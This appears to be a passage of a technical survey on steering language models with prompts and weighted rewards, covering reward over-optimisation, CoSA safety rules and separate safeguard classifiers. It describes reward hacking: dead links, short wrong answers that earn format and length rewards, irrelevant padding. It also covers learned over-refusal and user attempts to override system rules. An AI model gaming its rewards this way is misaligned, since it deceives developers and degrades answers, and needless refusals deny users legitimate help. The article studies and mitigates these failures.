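How well a prompt works also depends on whether it matches the model's default behavior. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) reports how well prompts produced various qualities, averaged over nine models.

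| Quality | Score | Opposite quality | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formal | 99.2% | Informal | 41.5% |
| Serious | 98.2% | Humorous | 83.9% |
| Unbiased | 96.4% | Biased | 57.6% |
| Non-toxic | 99.8% | Toxic | 15.4% |
| Truthful | 76.9% | Deceptive | 73.0% |

Some of the low scores are what developers want, since safety training should make a model resist requests for toxic text. The low score for informality is more surprising because informal text isn't dangerous. A high score for a model's usual behaviour, such as writing formally, may not reflect steering, because the model might have done the same without being asked.

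An alternative to prompting is to change the numbers a model computes internally while it writes. In the same study, one such method averaged 84.1% over the 23 qualities, compared with 80.3% for prompts, but did much worse on informality, at 15.4%. *RealControlBench* (2026) compared prompting with internal methods on five kinds of task and three models. No method was consistently best, and prompting remained a strong baseline.

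Frontier models also respond differently to the same instructions. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, gave six of them 300 pairs of prompts, one with a steering instruction and one without. GPT-5 withheld its reasoning but still gave the answer on 99 of 100 steered prompts. The other five models never did this in 500 steered prompts. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes resisted explicit instructions to suppress something, and the other four never did. A developer therefore has to retest a tag whenever the underlying model changes.

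### Several preferences at once

Most of these tests vary one quality at a time, but a preference vector always involves at least two. *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (2026) measured how well six small open models followed requested levels of one concept, both alone and with a second concept in the prompt. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no relation. On one concept, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma scored 0.52 when the prompt set a level for that concept only, but 0.02 when it also set a level for the other. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scored about 0.65 in both cases. Of the other four models, three scored close to zero even with a single concept, and one scored below zero.

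Longer lists of priorities appear to be even harder for models to follow. *Mind the Gap* (2026) gave each model a system prompt ranking 16 values, based on that model's earlier stated preferences. The ranking rarely made the model's choices more consistent with those values and often made them less so. Claude models consistently got worse. The paper also cites earlier work in which such prompts improved agreement by about 23% for three values but only about 4% for six.

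### Evidence from human votes

Prompting looks much better when the aim is to please a particular user rather than to hit an exact level. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) used about 115,000 votes from Arena, a website where people compare anonymous answers from two models, to estimate how much people value accuracy, length, tables and other features, and how much tastes vary.

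They then simulated 100 users with different tastes and turned each user's strongest style preferences into at most four plain instructions, such as a request for concise answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 100 prompts with and without the instructions. The estimated chance that a user would prefer the steered answer was 68%. Under the average user's tastes it was 49%, so the instructions tailored the answers to the individual user without making them better in general.

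This result is consistent with the poor calibration in other tests, because someone who likes short answers benefits from any reasonable cut in length, even if the model cuts more than they asked for. Many of the preferences were also simple to satisfy, such as whether to include a table. Links, emoji, tables and length produced nearly all of the gain, and accuracy contributed little, so the result doesn't extend to trade-offs such as helpfulness against harmlessness.

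The estimates are based on real votes, but no person compared the steered answers with the unsteered ones. The preference model can therefore miss faults that a reader would notice. Links raise an answer's score whether or not they work, and they account for 42% of the gain. If links were worth nothing to users, the steered answers would win 61% of the time.

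## When does steering a reward by prompt fail or become unsafe?

The preference model that Fradkin and colleagues estimated from Arena votes credits an answer for its links whether or not they work. A policy trained on that score could learn to fill its answers with dead links. This would be reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score by exploiting flaws or gaps in how developers measure quality. Over-optimisation is the stage of training when the score keeps rising while the answers get worse.

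### Several scorers, several breaking points

A developer using one reward model can stop training when answers start to get worse. If there are several, each may stop tracking answer quality at a different point, so no single stopping time suits them all. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) believe their paper, *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, is the first to study this problem. They trained GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the wording matched a human reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking or informing. They used an average of other measures of text quality and diversity in place of human judgement.

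When they trained on either reward alone, this independent average rose and then fell. They fitted a surface to the results from both kinds of run. Because the rewards were correlated, the surface peaked at a different pair of scores from the two separate peaks. A developer therefore can't find each reward's limit separately and combine them.

Extreme weights make over-optimisation more likely because a low score on one objective no longer offsets a high score on another. Suppose made-up references raise an answer's helpfulness score by 1 point and lower its honesty score by 2. If helpfulness has weight w and honesty has weight 1 − w, inventing references raises the combined reward when w is greater than 2(1 − w), or above two thirds. Changing the prompt from "60% helpful" to "70% helpful" is therefore enough to turn invented references from a net loss into a net gain, and at 100% only the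 KL penalty discourages them.

The policies that Lee and colleagues tested on HH-RLHF show this pattern when harmlessness has most of the weight, because they then learn from the flawed harmlessness scorer to refuse innocent questions.

A policy can also become less harmless without exploiting the reward, simply because the reward leaves harmlessness out. In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama 3 model on helpfulness comparisons alone. Its win rate for helpfulness rose from 50% to 68%, but its rate of harmless responses fell from 47% to 30%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) likewise separates exploiting a learned reward from neglecting qualities that nobody measures, and warns against combining them into one rate. A better harmlessness scorer would help prevent exploitation, but it wouldn't prevent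 neglect if its weight in the reward is zero.

### Hacking a sum of accurate rewards

A policy can also go wrong even when every scorer is accurate. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on maths problems. The model received three equally weighted rewards, each between 0 and 1, for a correct answer, the right format and an acceptable length. Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The policy had learned to write wrong answers that were short and correctly formatted, which earn two points out of three.

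Recovery is difficult because GRPO trains the policy on differences between responses to the same problem. Yuan and colleagues sampled groups of eight responses per problem. If all problems were equally hard, the drop in accuracy would raise the share of groups with no correct answer from 9% to 47%, and training on those groups can't make the policy prefer correct answers.

The table gives average results on three sets of competition problems, each out of 100.

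| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average of the three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Fixed equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| Adaptive weights | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

A developer who looked only at the last column would choose the policy with fixed weights, which solves far fewer problems than the untrained model.

The adaptive weights come from Yuan and colleagues' own method, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP). During training, it gives more weight to a reward that is low compared with the others, varies a lot or has stopped improving. The factor for a low reward is

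log(1 + e^(5(m − mᵢ))),

where mᵢ is the recent average of reward i and m is the mean of those averages. Suppose accuracy averages 0.1 and the other two rewards average 0.95. This factor alone would give accuracy a weight of 2.61 out of 3, so a tidy wrong answer would earn only 0.39.

AMRP gained 23 points of accuracy over fixed weights with GRPO, but only about 5 with GDPO and 3 with PPO, so much of the collapse seems specific to GRPO. AMRP also isn't much use for steering, because it corrects imbalances so strongly that the stated preference hardly matters. When Yuan and colleagues set the preferred weight on accuracy to twice that on format or length, accuracy was 60.2%, compared with 60.7% for equal preferred weights.

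Adding another reward can create a new opportunity for reward hacking. In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025), a policy got one reward for a correct final answer to a maths problem and another for diversity. It learned to solve the problem first and then add irrelevant text, which raised its diversity score without making the answer less correct. The researchers tried weighting diversity by how closely the response resembled the question, but the policy then added superficially related text. The problem didn't occur when a reward model scored the quality of the whole response.

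### Capping each score

Moskovitz and colleagues' remedy was to set a limit for each score at the point where it stops being a good guide. Their best method, a form of constrained RLHF, keeps the policy as close as possible to the starting model while bringing every average score to its limit. Training works with

closeness to the starting model + Σᵢ μᵢ (average scoreᵢ − limitᵢ).

The weights μᵢ, called Lagrange multipliers, change during training. A weight rises while its score is below the limit and falls while the score is above it. If the weight becomes negative, training pushes the score back down.

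This version and a similar one that lets scores exceed their limits both beat PPO with fixed weights. The first also stayed more stable when training lasted three times as long. Limits 10% higher or lower gave worse results, so a developer has to set them quite precisely. Finding the right limits requires repeated access to human ratings or some other trusted measure, although Moskovitz and colleagues also found a way to search for them within a single run. They tested only GPT-2 and two rewards.

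The method has the same drawback for steering as AMRP. If every score has to reach a fixed limit, the user's weights have no effect. Moskovitz and colleagues also tried a version that maximises a weighted sum and only stops each score from passing its limit, which would let the user's weights affect the result. It did worse than the other two, probably because training was less stable.

If a policy reads weights in its prompt, the developer's best available protection is probably to restrict the range of weights users can choose. The developer should also test both ends of that range with scorers not used in training. Better scorers would help too, and ICRM's penalty on excessive certainty is one attempt to build them.

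### When there is little to trade

Some controls have almost no effect. In Lee and colleagues' summarisation test, a scorer for general quality and one for faithfulness ranked 43.6% of pairs in the same order, and their rank correlation was −0.19. The correlation between harmlessness and helpfulness was −0.65. If two scores are independent, about one response in a hundred is in the top tenth on both, and training can make such responses more common whatever the weights. When the scorers usually disagree, these responses are much rarer, and the weights determine which quality suffers.

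Lee and colleagues also tried a different quality scorer. It agreed with the faithfulness scorer at nearly the same rate, 43.8%, but this time their policy wrote almost identical summaries for every weighting. Agreement between scorers is therefore a useful warning sign, but it doesn't predict exactly how much the weighting can change a policy's output.

Weights also matter little when scores rise and fall together. Yuan and colleagues trained the same Qwen3 model on ArmoRM's closely correlated scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. Adaptive weights raised the average score only from 78.9 to 79.5 out of 100, as measured by ArmoRM itself.

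A developer can easily check for this problem before training by scoring a sample of the starting model's responses, and after training by comparing the policy's responses at the two extreme weightings. If those responses hardly differ, removing the control is better than offering users a choice that has little effect.

### Does the request set the limit?

Huang and colleagues argue that the request limits which combinations of scores are possible. This is plausible, since a request for dangerous instructions may have no answer that is both safe and fully helpful.

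In one test, a model wrote 16, 32 or 64 responses to each of a set of ordinary requests from HelpSteer2 and safety-related requests from SafeRLHF. A language model rated helpfulness from 1 to 5, and a separate classifier judged safety. On the safety requests, more than 30% of responses got the lowest helpfulness rating, and extra samples didn't improve the ratings. On the ordinary requests, the share of responses rated 4 or 5 changed by less than 2%.

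These results are weak evidence of a limit. If the shares cover all the sampled responses, they should stay about the same however many responses the model writes, because the samples come from the same distribution. A limit would show up in the best response to each request rather than in these shares.

Their training experiment is more informative. For each request, they paired the highest-scoring safe response with the lowest-scoring unsafe one. They then trained on these pairs with DPO, using both kinds of request either together or one after the other.

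| Responses per request | Harmless, one run | Helpfulness win rate, one run | Harmless, in sequence | Helpfulness win rate, in sequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 99.5% | 54.4% | 99.8% | 39.6% |
| 32 | 99.6% | 53.0% | 97.9% | 34.4% |
| 64 | 99.4% | 54.3% | 97.5% | 46.4% |

When the model was trained on all objectives in one run, helpfulness stayed near 54% no matter how many responses there were to choose from, well below the 68% from training on helpfulness alone. When it was trained on the objectives in sequence, helpfulness fell by 5 points and then rose by 12, so it doesn't appear to have a fixed limit.

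Their remedy, Multi-Objective Reward Assimilation (MORA), changes the requests used in training.

1. It finds requests on which the policy's answers get low helpfulness scores.
2. A language model combines each one with a different kind of request, producing several new versions.
3. The policy answers each version several times, and MORA keeps versions that draw both acceptable and unacceptable answers.
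4. It picks the version with the largest gap in reward between the best acceptable answer and the worst unacceptable one, and trains on that pair with DPO.

Huang and colleagues replaced their pure safety data with 5,856 examples made this way. With both objectives in one run, MORA gave harmless responses to 96.5% of test requests and had a helpfulness win rate of 79.1%. Their version of MO-ODPO scored 95.0% on harmlessness and 69.1% on helpfulness, while ordinary DPO scored 56.2% and 71.1%.

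That is a real improvement, but it mostly shows that the earlier limit came from the training data. The tests measured helpfulness on one set of requests and harmlessness on another, so a policy could improve on both by getting better at telling the two kinds of request apart. MORA doesn't change what a user asks, and a plainly dangerous request may still have no answer that is both helpful and harmless. The main lesson for steering is that training should include requests that the policy can answer in clearly different ways.

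### Who should set the weight on harmlessness?

If the prompt includes a weight for harmlessness, a user can set it to zero. Training on random weights teaches the policy to ignore harm in that case, because the reward doesn't depend on it.

The case for letting people change safety settings is that one standard doesn't suit everyone. In *Controllable Safety Alignment*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024) point out that alcohol is legal for adults in most Western countries and prohibited in many others. Game developers need violent dialogue, and people who run harassment training have to recognise discriminatory language. In one test, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 rules for a public prosecutor's office that allowed discussion of bias in the choice of victims, but the model refused to answer when asked why the targets in a case might all be male students of colour. Training a separate model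 for each of these groups would be very expensive.

The argument for fixed limits is that a prompt may harm people other than its writer. If someone asks for shorter answers and they turn out too short, that person is the one mostly affected, but a request for less caution about weapons or private information may put others at risk, and they have no say in the reward weights. The policy also can't verify who wrote its prompt or why.

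The case for fixed limits is stronger when the user is anonymous. Zhang and colleagues' examples mostly involve organisations with a known purpose, which a provider can identify and hold responsible. The examples support letting a game studio change its safety rules, but they don't show that every player should be able to.

### Keeping a floor outside the user's reach

One simple design gives harmlessness a minimum weight f and lets the user control the rest:

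harmlessness weight = f + (1 − f) × (weight the user asks for).

If the minimum harmlessness weight f is 0.3, a user who asks for zero gets 0.3, but a dangerous answer can still outscore a refusal. Suppose the dangerous answer scores 2 on helpfulness and −3 on harmlessness, while the refusal scores −1 and 2. With weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on harmlessness, the dangerous answer totals 0.5 and the refusal −0.1. The refusal wins only if the harmlessness weight exceeds 0.375, and an even more helpful dangerous answer would raise that threshold.

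A minimum harmlessness score is safer than a weight on harmlessness because helpfulness can't make up for failing it. The user's weights then affect only the choice among acceptable answers. The developer should also apply the minimum during training, so that the policy never earns a reward for an answer below it. The protection this rule gives still depends on how accurate the harmlessness scorer is.

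Zhang and colleagues' Controllable Safety Alignment (CoSA) framework restricts who can change a model's safety rules. An authorised person, such as a safety expert at a game studio, writes a description of what the model may and may not produce. One example allows graphic fights but not severed limbs. The provider reviews the description, changes it if necessary and places it in the system prompt. End users can use the resulting service but have no direct access to the adjustable model.

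CoSA steers the policy by training a single model to follow written safety rules in general, so the provider can change the rules later without retraining it. Zhang and colleagues combined eight categories of risk in every way and wrote each combination in ten styles, giving 2,560 sets of rules. They gave each response an error score, adding a small penalty for each permitted risk, a medium one for failing to answer and a large one for each forbidden risk. They then used supervised fine-tuning and DPO to train the model to prefer responses with lower error scores.

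The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on rules like those used in training.

| Version | Helpful and within the rules | Helpful but against the rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rules and five examples in the prompt | 28.6% | 1.8% |
| After CoSA training | 52.0% | 5.2% |
| After CoSA training, with the model filtering its own answers | 45.5% | 3.0% |

Zhang and colleagues summarise performance in one score, which adds an answer's helpfulness if it follows the rules and subtracts it if it doesn't. Training nearly doubled this score, from 0.217 to 0.408, even though violations nearly tripled. An answer that follows the rules cancels an equally helpful one that breaks them, which is far too lenient where a violation could cause serious harm. The violation rate was 8.0% with risk categories held out of training, and also when people judged answers to 200 prompts from five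 realistic situations. The experiments tested the model but not the review process, on which the framework's safety largely depends.

### Checking answers with a separate model

With violation rates like these, a provider needs a further check on the answers. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open models for this purpose, with 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. Each takes a developer's written rules and a message or conversation, generates reasoning in text, and outputs a verdict on whether the content breaks the rules. OpenAI calls the rules a "policy", which is unrelated to the policy that writes answers. The rules steer the safeguard model much as a principle steers a reward model. The developer decides what to do with the verdict, such as blocking an answer.

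In *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency*, ROOST, which worked on the release, welcomes others' ability to apply their own rules instead of OpenAI's. They can also change those rules quickly when new harms appear, without training another classifier.

Following several sets of rules at once is still difficult. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger model judged 46.3% of test items correctly under every set of rules it was given, and the smaller one 43.6%. The ordinary gpt-oss models scored about 32%. The test is strict, since a model that was right 86% of the time on each of five independent sets of rules would score only 47%. But OpenAI also says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better on complex risks.

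Reasoning about every message is also slow and compute-intensive. OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to choose which content its internal version should examine, but in some launches safety reasoning still took up to 16% of total computing power. OpenAI often starts with strict rules for a new product and adjusts them as it learns about the risks.

The models were also trained to resolve conflicting instructions by giving priority to the provider's system message, then the developer's message, then the user's. In one test, where a user's message tried to override a rule in the system message, the larger model followed the rule 72.8% of the time and the smaller one 51.2%. The ordinary versions did better, at 78.0% and 63.9%. OpenAI considers this less important because it doesn't recommend the models for direct use by the public. For a steerable policy that the public does use, the result is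 a reason to enforce safety limits in the surrounding software as well as in the prompt.
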